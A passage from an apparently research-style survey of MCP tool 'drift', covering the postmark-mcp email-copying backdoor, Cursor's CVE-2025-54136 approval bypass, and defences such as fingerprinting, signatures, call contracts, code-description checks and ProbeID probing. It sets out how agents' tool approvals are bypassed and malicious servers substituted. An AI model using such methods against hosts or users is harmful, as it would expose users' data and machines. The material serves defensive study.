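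These changes were also spread very unevenly between the two groups of servers. Of the 1,197 schema changes, 87 appeared in 337 comparisons of official reference servers and 1,110 in 228 comparisons of popular third-party servers. Ameur and colleagues therefore present their counts as proof that such changes happen, not as a rate for all MCP servers.

Code can change even when the version number does not. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found a server on an administrator's workstation that had run with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages a program needs to run) in five weeks. The administrator had pinned the server to one exact release, but the launcher fetched the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed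 version, including its cryptography library. Neither registry study could have detected these changes. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found 23 whose recommended installation had the same weakness.

### postmark-mcp

All the changes described so far could be ordinary maintenance. The best-known malicious change was to postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. According to the security company Koi, the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club, a domain connected to the package's developer. The copied messages could include password resets and invoices.

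The package was never an official Postmark product. Postmark says the developer impersonated the company, built trust over 15 versions and then added the backdoor. Koi found that the developer had taken the code from Postmark's genuine repository and published it on npm under the same name. Outsiders don't know whether the developer planned the theft from the start, but the early versions only sent email, so 1.0.16 was drift either way. The backdoor was also a new side effect that didn't change the tool's responses, because the tool still sent each email and reported success.

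Koi's risk engine flagged the release because the code's behaviour had changed. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations but left existing copies running.

The scale of the theft is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each represented an organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025 and puts downloads before removal at a little over 1,643, which is only slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because one developer's automated builds can fetch a package many times.

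### CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor

CVE-2025-54136 was a flaw in a host, Cursor, which is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A project's files can specify which MCP servers Cursor starts and with what command. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the user to approve each server once and tied the approval to the name of the server's entry. It did not check whether the command under that name had changed.

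An attacker who could edit a shared project would first add an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text. A colleague would open the project and approve the entry when prompted. The attacker would then replace the command but keep the entry's name. The next time the colleague opened the project, Cursor would run the new command without asking. The researchers demonstrated this with a command that gave them remote control of the machine and ran every time the project opened.

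MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected and states that an attacker needed permission to write to a repository with an approved server, or some way to edit files on the victim's machine. Charikov and colleagues reported the problem to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it on 29 July. Cursor now requires new approval after any change to the entry, even an added space. The security company Tenable states that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure. The flaw is evidence that a host can apply an approval to something the user never saw, but it isn't a case of malicious drift in real use.

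### Later cases and how rare they are

A clearer case of a hijacked MCP server came a year after postmark-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes findings by the security company CloudSEK about dforge-mcp, a legitimate package. On 9 September 2026, someone used the maintainer's account to publish a release that opened a remote shell when the server started. The release remained the latest version for about 35 minutes. It carried valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, because the attacker had put the malicious code into the project's own repository and let its normal build process run. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

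Other attacks in 2026 hit agents and their plugins. In February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of the coding assistant Cline that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, though Cline's maintainers saw no malicious behaviour beyond the unwanted installation. In September, attackers compromised a memory plugin for agents and a related Python package, adding programs that steal developers' secrets, as Zanki reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026). On 29 October, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours. It installed a backdoor and affected at most 5,000 users, according to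 Cursor's notice in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

Other malicious servers are harmful from the first release, so they aren't cases of drift. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and start stealing data before the agent's first call.

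This leaves two named MCP servers, postmark-mcp and dforge-mcp, with a confirmed malicious release after clean ones. Help Net Security reports that a worm also hit some MCP-themed Python packages in June 2026. In roughly the same year, Kraishan counted 16,627 changes in the registry. The two counts don't give a rate, because the attacked packages came from software libraries and may not have been in the registry. But even with ten times as many cases, confirmed malicious releases would be very rare compared with ordinary changes.

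The true number of malicious changes is probably higher, because people can confirm only the cases they discover. Researchers can examine an old package release, as Koi did, but the provider of a remote server can add malicious code for a day and remove it without leaving a copy. Kraishan found no hidden instructions to the model in any of the 14,353 servers scanned. But that scan looked only for obvious wording in public source code, so it would have missed the extra line in postmark-mcp, which contained no such instructions.

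## Checking declarations and source code for changes

A host can look for drift without calling a tool, because every tool list contains the current definitions, and the user sometimes has the code as well. The easiest check is to compare the current definition with the one the user approved. This works for both remote and local servers and doesn't require interpreting the text. If only the code has changed, finding the change without calling the tool requires reading the code, which is impossible when it runs on someone else's machine.

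### Fingerprinting a definition

A fingerprint is a short value that a hash function, such as SHA-256, computes from a text. SHA-256 always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different value, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. A host can therefore compare fingerprints instead of whole definitions:

1. The host rewrites the definition in a standard form.
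2. It computes the fingerprint of that form.
3. When the user approves the tool, the host stores the fingerprint with the server's identity and the tool's name.
4. Each time the server sends its tool list, the host repeats the first two steps and compares the result with the stored value.

The standard form is necessary because JSON allows many ways of writing the same definition. A server may send `name` before `description` today and after it tomorrow, or add line breaks, without changing anything that matters. A typical standard form puts the fields in alphabetical order and removes the spaces between them. Part of `find_invoice` would then look like this:

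```json
{"annotations":{"openWorldHint":false,"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Look up an invoice by customer and month. Returns the amount and whether the customer has paid.","name":"find_invoice"}
```

The text on both sides of the comparison has to be in exactly the same form. Bharti's scanner removed the whitespace around each registry description it judged, then stored a hash of the result. A separate program later checked these judgements against the registry, but it hashed the raw text. It reported 781 descriptions as changed, and 34 of those reports were false because only the surrounding whitespace differed. Bharti advises reproducing the original procedure exactly or, better, calling the same code.

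*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) follows this advice for signed documents. The signer and the verifier both sort the fields and the members of each array, and write a missing key name as `null`, so they always compute the same bytes. Sorting arrays would need more care in a tool definition, because order does not matter in `required` but does matter in some other JSON Schema arrays.

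A host can also skip the standard form and compare raw text. Cursor does something close to this for its server entries, where even an added space triggers a new approval. This is safe but causes some unnecessary prompts. A standard form that removes too much is more dangerous. *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), an article by the security vendor Waxell, describes an experiment by Mohammadreza Rashidi with Unicode characters that most programs don't display. The person approving the tool couldn't see instructions written in these characters, but the model received them intact. If the standard form dropped such characters, the fingerprint would stay the same when an attacker added them, so the host should hash everything the model will read.

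A fingerprint can reveal changes only in the fields it covers. The scanner mcp-scan used to hash only the description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's input schema. According to Waxell's article, the company's product hashes the name, description and input schema but not the annotations. A provider could therefore relabel a tool as read-only without changing the fingerprint.

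A fingerprint also doesn't show what changed. To show the user the old and new wording side by side, a host has to store the approved definition as well, which takes very little space.

### How many prompts this causes

Pinning a tool to one fingerprint means asking the user to approve it again after every edit to its definition. Ameur and colleagues counted how often this would have happened over 21 months of releases from the 39 server packages in their study. They compared four rules for deciding when to ask again.

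| Rule | The host asks again when | Tools to re-approve |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Anything in it changes | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema | The schema changes | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The schema may allow something new | 645 |
| Compatibility | A call that used to be valid might now fail | 617 |

All four rules would also ask about the 907 tools that new releases added.

Third-party servers account for 1,895 of the 2,004 re-approvals, an average of at least 126 per server. The count is high partly because each re-approval concerns one tool, and a single release can change many tools in the same way. One server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools. The researchers compared 565 pairs of successive releases, so a host that grouped changes by release would have shown at most 565 prompts.

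Of the 2,004 re-approvals, 807 came from edits to a description or title alone, which the other three rules ignore. These edits can matter because a new description can lead the model to use a tool differently. A description can also contain facts about behaviour, such as GitHub's new default for `private`. If a provider records a new default only there, a rule that ignores descriptions will miss it.

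The compatibility rule asks the wrong question for this purpose. It would have accepted all 412 of the changes that kept old calls valid while allowing the agent to send something new, including the `shell` argument in Desktop Commander. SchemaCaps, the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, keeps an approval only if the new schema allows nothing that the old one excluded:

```
π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

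S is the approved schema and S′ is the new one. K is the set of arguments that could affect what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. K includes every argument by default, so the rule does not depend on anyone labelling arguments correctly. π_K[S] is the set of all value combinations that the arguments in K can take in calls that S accepts. An omitted argument takes its declared default, or the value "server decides" if the schema declares no default.

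The rule has to consider combinations of arguments because arguments can depend on each other. Suppose a schema requires either `id` or `full_path`. If the provider drops this requirement, a call can now omit both. Checking each argument separately would miss the change because a call could already omit either one.

No program can decide for every pair of schemas whether one allows more than the other, so SchemaCaps asks the user when it can't determine this. Even so, in a test with 600 artificial changes, an earlier version silently kept the approval in 27 of the 330 cases where the schema had widened, while the corrected version did so in none.

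SchemaCaps requires 645 re-approvals, only slightly more than the compatibility rule, and catches all 412 of those widenings. SchemaCaps acknowledges that this many questions still encourages people to click "allow" without reading, and it does not measure how many of the questions users would find unnecessary. The rule also misses changes to anything it doesn't check. If a malicious provider changed the code and edited only the description in the same release, SchemaCaps would not prompt the user, whereas pinning the whole definition at least would.

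Neither rule helps if the definition stays the same. The researchers staged several attacks in which a changed tool sent a report to an outsider or ran an action it shouldn't have. Pinning and the default version of SchemaCaps blocked every attack that visibly changed the schema, but the attack succeeded under every rule when only the server's behaviour changed.

### Which hosts ask again after a change

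Few hosts seem to make any such comparison. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues built a server that changes its `read_file` tool during a session. The new version drops the sandbox restriction and adds a `webhookUrl` argument, which can send data to an outside address. The tool's name and description stay the same, and the server sends a change notice. The researchers tested some products against this server and checked the source code or documentation of others.

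| Product | Type | How they checked | What happens when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Library | Ran it, read the source | The new definition takes effect |
| MCP Python SDK | Library | Ran it, read the source | The new definition takes effect |
| Vercel AI SDK | Library | Ran it, read the source | The new definition takes effect, unless the developer turns on a drift check |
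| VS Code | Host | Read the source | The approval carries over |
| Claude Code | Host | Read the documentation | The tool list refreshes, and permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Host | Read the documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Host | Read the documentation | Unknown |
| mcp-scan | Scanner | Ran it, read the source | No warning |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine prompts for a new approval by default. The evidence is weaker for the four host applications, because the researchers ran none of them. They read VS Code's source code, which is good evidence, but documentation can omit an existing check. Developers can also add a comparison on top of the three libraries. In the two official kits, though, change notices reach the application only if its developer has written code to handle them.

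The optional check in the Vercel kit reports any change to a tool's definition. The scanner pinned descriptions up to version 0.4.5 but removed the feature in 0.4.6.

Cursor's renewed approvals cover only a server's entry in the configuration, which specifies how to start or reach the server. The running server supplies the tool definitions later, and Cursor's documentation does not mention what happens when they change.

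*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states more broadly that clients neither store nor verify fingerprints of approved definitions. The survey found no client that does either by default, though the Vercel kit offers an optional check.

Many hosts have no approval to renew. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to trace what happens by default to an ordinary MCP tool call in 41 open-source hosts and development kits. They found no approval step in 32 of these products (16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits). A second agent from another vendor repeated the tracing for 20 of the products and agreed with the first every time. A drift check in hosts without an approval step would have to add an approval prompt, or at least a warning.

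Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt the user before ordinary tool calls. This gives the user another chance to notice a strange argument, but a user who sees only the current call can't tell that the tool's definition has changed.

Annotations can remove even the prompt that asks the user to confirm a tool call. VS Code skips it for tools marked as read-only, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, skips it for some combinations of labels. A provider who adds a read-only label to an approved tool can therefore stop the host from asking for confirmation. SchemaCaps asks the user when a provider removes a read-only label, but not when a provider adds one. For these hosts, the fingerprint should cover the annotations too.

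### What signatures and attestation add

A fingerprint shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Someone who takes over a server, or intercepts its traffic, can send new text under the old name. A digital signature addresses this. The provider signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

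Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers to MCP tool definitions. Any change to a definition requires a new version with a new signature. When a host receives a definition, it first checks the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks up the version that the user approved:

- If the version number is the same but the fingerprint differs, the host records possible tampering and asks the user again.
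- If the version is newer, the host asks the user to approve it.
- If the version is older, the host follows a policy to allow it, warn the user or block it.

The last case deserves more attention than the proposal gives it. Kim and Kang found that returning to an older release of the GitHub server made new repositories public. Both releases were genuine. A provider's signature on an old definition would normally still be valid, so a host that allowed older versions would accept the rollback without notifying the user.

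ETDI was partly designed to stop rug pulls, but it would probably miss the one its paper uses as an example. In the example, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" fetches a new background image each day. Weeks after approval, the provider changes the code on the server so that the tool also uploads financial documents, but keeps the version number at 1.0. The name, description, schema and declared permissions can all stay the same, so the old signature remains valid and the fingerprint still matches.

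Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the service behind it. The fingerprint would reveal a change to the service's inputs or outputs. But the contract is also a declaration, and a provider who adds a secret upload has no reason to mention it there.

A signature also proves only that someone used the right key. In the dforge-mcp attack, the malicious release carried valid provenance because the attacker used the project's own build process. The developer of postmark-mcp could easily have signed version 1.0.16, since that person published every version.

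Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission works at the server level. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address, stating the server's identity, publisher and clearance (the most sensitive class of data it may handle). Before using any tool, the host checks the signature against a list of trusted keys locked at startup. It also checks that the key's owner is allowed to vouch for that clearance, and that the clearance is high enough for the data involved. If the document lists particular web hosts, the server must be on one of them.

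Passing these checks admits the server but not all of its tools. The operator keeps a separate list of permitted tool names for each server, and the host refuses any other name before sending anything over the network. To test the host, Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected all of them. This was expected, because the list requires an exact match and the model had no trusted key, but it shows that the implementation follows its rules.

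The scheme is far from general use. The project began with Google's Gmail server, but Google publishes no signed manifest for it. Metere's host instead relies on a connector that has its own signed manifest, so the signature shows that the connector's publisher, not Google, vouches for Google's address.

The signed document contains no tool definitions. If Google added an argument to the permitted tool `search_threads` or changed what the tool does, the server's identity would still be valid and the tool's name would still be on the list. Metere acknowledges this and leaves changes after admission to a separate monitor. The document gives that monitor a verified identity under which to store fingerprints. Without that identity, an attacker could impersonate the server on first contact, and the host would record the attacker's definitions as the approved ones.

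### Checking each call against a contract

A host can also compare each call with a record of what the operator approved. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that does this for tools built on web services. The operator writes a contract for each tool, stating its name, permitted versions, input schema, side effects and other limits. The contract also contains the fingerprint of an OpenAPI file, which describes a web service in a standard format. The program makes ten checks on every call.

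| Check | It fails when | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No contract exists for the contract ID in the call | Block |
| Version | The contract doesn't allow the requested version | Block |
| Tool name | The call names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| Scope | The caller lacks a required permission | Block |
| Input schema | The arguments don't fit the approved schema | Block |
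| Provenance | The OpenAPI file was missing or didn't match its fingerprint at startup | Block |
| Side effect | The call declares a stronger effect than the contract allows | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the call states that nobody gave it | Block |
| Payload limit | The arguments are too large | Warn |
| Audit class | The call declares a lower sensitivity than the contract | Review |

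The four verdicts are allow, warn, review and block. If several checks fail, the most severe verdict applies. The program only returns a verdict, and the host has to act on it.

In shadow mode, the program makes the same checks and records what it would have decided, but it lets every call through. Before letting it block any calls, an operator can run it this way for a few weeks to see how many ordinary calls it would have blocked.

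Checking calls in this way can catch some drift in a tool's definition. Suppose a provider adds a `shell` argument to a tool whose approved schema allows no extra fields. If the model reads the new definition and sends a value for `shell`, the call fails the schema check. The operator learns of the change only when the model uses the new argument, but the call doesn't reach the tool if the host blocks calls that fail the check.

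Gupta tested the program on 45 invented cases, of which 35 contained a fault and 10 were safe. It detected all 35 faults, blocking 29 cases, marking three for review and issuing warnings for three, and it allowed all the safe cases. Checking only the input schema detected 8 of the 35 faults. In shadow mode, the program reached the same verdicts but let all 45 calls proceed. A full check took 0.18 milliseconds on average.

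The gap between 35 and 8 is less impressive than it looks because only eight of the faults concerned the schema, and the schema check found all of them. The other 27 included wrong tool names, missing permissions and oversized arguments, each of which a different check tests for directly. A perfect score shows that the checks work as written, but not what share of real drift they would catch, and ten safe cases are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Gupta likewise claims only coverage of the supplied cases.

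Several checks also rely on what the caller reports. The side-effect check compares the contract with an effect level included in the call, and it passes if the call includes no level. If a host fills in this level from the tool's annotations, a false read-only label will satisfy the check.

The provenance check is weaker than its name suggests. It runs only when the program starts, and it compares a stored fingerprint with the operator's own copy of the OpenAPI file. In one test, Gupta edited the file while the program was running, and the program's decisions didn't change until it restarted. None of the 45 cases involved a mismatched file, so switching this check off didn't change the score.

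ToolContractGate cannot detect a change in the service behind an unchanged declaration, as Gupta states. If a provider rewrites the code of `find_invoice` so that it also deletes old invoices, the call still has the right name, version and arguments, and all ten checks pass.

### Comparing descriptions with code

Where the code is available, a reviewer can check whether what a tool does matches its description. Shi and colleagues automated this with DCIChecker, which analyses servers written in Python without running their tools. It extracts each tool's name, schema and description from the source code. It then collects the tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls, up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests or reading secret settings. A language model compares the collected code with the description.

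The main difficulty is that a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. The model tends to agree if asked whether the description and code are consistent, unless the mismatch is obvious, but tends to find something wrong if asked whether they are inconsistent. DCIChecker therefore prompts the model with both questions. If the two answers agree, including on the type of inconsistency, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, it gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt and requests a final decision.

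Shi and colleagues tested each approach on 400 real tools that people had labelled by hand, of which 197 were inconsistent and 203 were consistent. These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Method | Inconsistent tools found, of 197 | Consistent tools wrongly flagged, of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| First question only | 93 | 4 |
| Second question only | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 |

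The first question alone missed more than half of the inconsistencies, while the second found them all but also raised many false alarms. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so many of the results depended on the third prompt. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and a current model might not need as much prompting.

Of the tools that the combined method flagged, 96.0% were really inconsistent (its precision), and it found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools (its recall). The precision should carry over to similar servers, but the recall is too high because the researchers sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. In the full dataset, it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so the share of inconsistent tools that it missed is much larger there than in the sample.

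It's possible to correct for this. People found 5 inconsistent tools among the 200 that DCIChecker had passed, or 2.5%. It passed 15,123 tools in the full dataset and flagged 1,907:

```
missed = 2.5% × 15,123 ≈ 378
found  = 96% × 1,907 ≈ 1,831
recall = 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%
```

With only five misses, the recall estimate is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. That is still good for an automatic check, but a tool that passes may not match its description.

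The full dataset contains 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. The share rises to 11.2% if we exclude the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare. Allowing for false positives and false negatives, about 13% of the tools with descriptions were probably inconsistent.

Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35%. As with changes to registry entries, a small group of servers accounted for most of them (183 servers had 60% of the flagged tools). Someone who connects an agent to several servers is therefore quite likely to include an inconsistent tool, though many mismatches are minor.

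The most common fault, found in 35% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code did. This usually wastes a call rather than causing harm. About a quarter involved undisclosed side effects. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file", but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as only echoing a message, but it also added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.

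In *Don’t believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem a few months earlier. Their method, MCPDiff, covered 10,240 servers and graded each match between description and code on four levels, according to Shi and colleagues. MCPDiff concentrates on what the code does but the description omits, while DCIChecker also looks for promises that the code doesn't keep and for vague wording. A low grade from MCPDiff therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a flag from DCIChecker, and the two studies' rates of inconsistency can't be compared directly.

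Shi and colleagues also ran both methods on the same tools. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the labelled sample, MCPDiff found 90 and DCIChecker found 192. This comparison is unfair to MCPDiff, since almost all of the 197 were included as inconsistent because DCIChecker had flagged them. A second test used 280 inconsistencies created by a model and a human expert, 40 of each type. MCPDiff found 112 of these and DCIChecker found 263.

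The second test is better but still favours DCIChecker, whose prompts use the same seven types. MCPDiff did well on data leaks, which matched its purpose, finding 38 of 40. Shi and colleagues had to rebuild it from the published description, so the original may perform differently. DCIChecker's weak point was ambiguity, where it found 26 of 40 cases.

Descriptions can also mislead a model in smaller ways. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong explanations of parameters on 3,449 of 10,831 servers, or 32%. A firm that checks a tool against its declaration will therefore often be relying on a text that was wrong from the start.

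DCIChecker could also detect drift if someone ran it on every release, but it would miss changes to behaviour that the description doesn't cover. For example, the Git server's repair stopped it from overwriting files, but a vague enough description would fit the code both before and after the repair.

Comparing the code of two releases directly avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on the description. This is closer to how Koi caught postmark-mcp. DCIChecker's approach might also have flagged the hidden copy of each email as an undisclosed data leak, but the tool itself couldn't have examined the package, because it reads only Python and postmark-mcp was written for npm.

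### Why remote servers defeat source inspection

All of these code checks assume that the reviewer has the code that will run, but MCP gives a host no way to request it from a remote server. Even if the provider publishes source code that matches the description, MCP provides no way to confirm that the server is running that code. The provider could be running an older release, a modified copy or a different program, and could switch between them without changing the published code.

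Signing doesn't solve this either. The host can verify a provider's signatures on its source code, its tool definitions and a document stating its identity, but these signatures don't prove which program answered a particular call. Stronger proof would require the machine to report what it is running in a way the provider can't forge, and neither ETDI nor Attested Tool-Server Admission attempts this.

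Some local packages have the same weakness because part of their code is hosted elsewhere. The PDF converter runs on the user's machine, but an outside service whose code the user can't read does the conversion. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its main functions from a content delivery network each time it runs. An attacker who compromises the delivery network can replace those functions after a security team has approved the package, without changing the package's own files.

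A change can go unnoticed even in an ordinary library. DCIChecker follows calls within a project but does not read the code of the outside packages the project depends on. The server that Corelight found could change through such packages while its own release stayed fixed. To catch such changes, a reviewer would have to pin and inspect every one of these packages.

If the small firm's accounting server is remote, neither a fingerprint nor a signature would have revealed the June fix to `find_invoice`. The firm could have noticed it only by calling the tool.

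## Testing a tool with known inputs

A probe is a test call with a known input, used to check whether a tool still answers as it did before. When the small firm approved `find_invoice` in March, it could have used the tool to look up twenty invoices from the previous year, saved the answers, and repeated the lookups in June. If customers had paid some of those invoices by bank transfer, the provider's fix would have changed the answers for them from unpaid to paid.

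Old invoices make better test inputs than current ones. An answer about a current invoice can change because a customer has just paid, which isn't drift. Payments on last year's invoices have finished, so a different answer about one of them probably comes from a change in the tool.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure with calculated error limits. The procedure is designed to catch rug pulls and impostors that copy a trusted tool's description, but it can detect any change that affects the responses to its probes.

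### How ProbeID compares responses

1. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID generates a bank of inputs that fit the tool's input schema, up to 512 of them in the experiments. They include extreme values, permitted options, and calls with and without the optional arguments.
2. It calls the tool with each input and stores the response in a standard form. This step removes twelve kinds of volatile field, such as timestamps and request identifiers, which differ on every call. It also sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places.
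3. Before an agent uses the tool later, ProbeID draws a secret random sample from the bank and repeats those calls.
4. It measures the distance between each new response and the stored one, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different), and takes the average.
5. If the average is below a threshold, ProbeID accepts the tool. Otherwise it abstains, and the host can refuse the call or ask a person.

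If several tools are presented as the approved one, ProbeID picks the closest match, but only if it is closer than the runner-up by a set margin.

Removing volatile fields prevents false alarms but also hides some changes. One of the twelve removed fields is `date`, so if a tool returned invoice dates in a field with that name, its provider could change every date and the distance would stay at 0.

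There are two ways to measure the distance. Exact comparison scores a response as 1 if anything in it has changed and 0 otherwise. Structural comparison scores the fraction of fields that changed, so a response with one changed field out of five scores 0.2. Structural comparison helps with tools whose answers vary a little on every call, but it makes small changes in steady tools harder to see.

### How many probes are enough

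Chen and colleagues give a formula for the number of probes needed to pick the genuine tool from a group of candidates:

```
m > (2/γ²) · log(2(n+k)/δ)
```

- m is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- γ (gamma) is the margin, meaning how much further the closest wrong candidate is from the stored responses than the genuine tool is, on average over all inputs.
- n is the number of tools in the registry, and k is the number of impostors added to it, so n + k is the largest possible number of candidates.
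- δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of picking a wrong candidate.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose there are nine candidates, the margin is 0.2 and the error limit is 5%:

```
m > (2/0.2²) × log(2 × 9/0.05)
  = 50 × log(360)
  = 50 × 5.886
  ≈ 294.3
```

ProbeID would therefore need 295 probes per candidate, or 2,655 calls in total. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent measurements is likely to be from the true average. With 295 probes per candidate, there is at least a 95% chance that all nine measured distances are within 0.1 of their true values. Since the true distances are at least 0.2 apart, the genuine tool will then have the smallest measured distance.

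The number of probes depends far more on the margin than on the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates to 18 adds only 34 probes to the 295, while halving the margin to 0.1 raises the total to 1,178.

The formula assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates. A firm that wants to know whether its accounting server has drifted has only one candidate, so there is nothing to rank. In this case ProbeID accepts the tool if its distance is no more than its normal variation plus an allowance for sampling error:

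```
allowance = √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )
```

At a 5% error limit, the allowance is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512.

The chance that a sample includes any input affected by a change is simpler to calculate. If a change affects 5% of inputs, each random probe has a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that all 32 probes miss it is 0.95³², or about 19%, so at least one will hit it about 81% of the time.

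ProbeID may still accept a changed tool even when its probes hit the change. With 32 probes, the standard rule's allowance for an otherwise perfectly steady tool is 0.24, so it accepts up to seven mismatches, while a change affecting 5% of inputs produces fewer than two on average. Even with 512 probes, the allowance is 0.06, which is still more than 5%. Chen and colleagues found this problem when they altered the answers to one input in twenty on 22 local tools. The standard rule accepted 14 of the altered tools, even with all 512 probes.

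If a tool always gives the same answer to the same question, it would be better to treat any mismatch as a change. The researchers later tried stricter rules of this kind, and they caught every alteration that affected at least one stored response. With the whole bank and structural comparison, the stricter rule also rejected every harmless update that changed an answer. This evidence is weaker than a fresh test would give, because the researchers chose the rules after seeing the first results.

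### Results with malicious replacements

To measure how often ProbeID would miss a rug pull, Chen and colleagues used ten tools whose malicious replacements had given wrong values to an agent. For eight of the ten, at least one input in the bank exposed the change. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size for each tool. The table shows how often ProbeID accepted the replacements for those eight tools.

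| Probes | Accepted with exact comparison | Accepted with structural comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

Structural comparison did much worse because several tools were unit converters that return multiple fields, and the replacement changed only one field. Results also differed widely between tools, which the averages don't show. With eight probes, exact comparison accepted the altered speed converter in 0.5% of samples but the altered body mass calculator in 65%.

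Neither method refused a genuine tool in this test, but these tools are calculators, which give the same answer every time. The false alarm rate would probably be higher for a search engine.

The other two replacements passed every time, whatever the number of probes. One replaced a tool that computes the determinant of a matrix the agent has already stored under a name. The probes used invented names, so the genuine tool and the replacement both reported that no such matrix existed. The other replaced a tool that converts units in batches. ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none involved a conversion that the attacker had altered.

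The researchers also tested whether ProbeID would protect an agent during tasks. They ran 16 tasks from the MCP-Bench benchmark, using Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, as the agent. The tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, and medical and scientific calculation. In some runs, the researchers replaced genuine servers with malicious ones that had the same names and descriptions. Afterwards, they repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find out which values had been wrong.

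| | Malicious servers, no check | Malicious servers, with ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The number of affected tasks was the same in all three runs of each condition. All 20 wrong values that got through came from the determinant tool and the batch converter.

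Measured task success was 100% in every condition, with or without malicious servers. A model that rated how completely the agent had finished each task gave slightly higher average scores with the malicious servers than with the genuine ones (7.89 against 7.75 out of 10, without ProbeID). The same model ran the agent, which may have made the ratings lenient. Still, an operator who monitored only task completion would have seen no sign of trouble. The test also doesn't show that ProbeID made the agent's final answers more accurate, because the researchers counted wrong inputs to the agent, not wrong conclusions.

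ProbeID made 126,428 probe calls in a run where the agent itself made 1,323 calls. Exact comparison with 32 probes needed 8,412 probe calls and left eight tasks affected instead of nine. Because that result comes from a single run, it is good evidence that exact comparison needs fewer calls, but not that it protects better.

### Eleven weeks of real tools

All of these replacements were artificial. To see how real tools behave, Chen and colleagues recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, repeating the same inputs eleven times over 77 days. They fixed the version of each server and called only tools they had listed as read-only.

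Seven of the 59 tools changed by more than their normal variation, and none of the changes was evidence of malice:

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of error messages, after a reinstall of the same versions | Probably a different version of a library that the servers depend on |
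| A tool that recommends AWS documentation | The recommendations, which moved further from the originals over 55 days until the distance reached 1 | Unknown, but probably in the online service that the tool queries |

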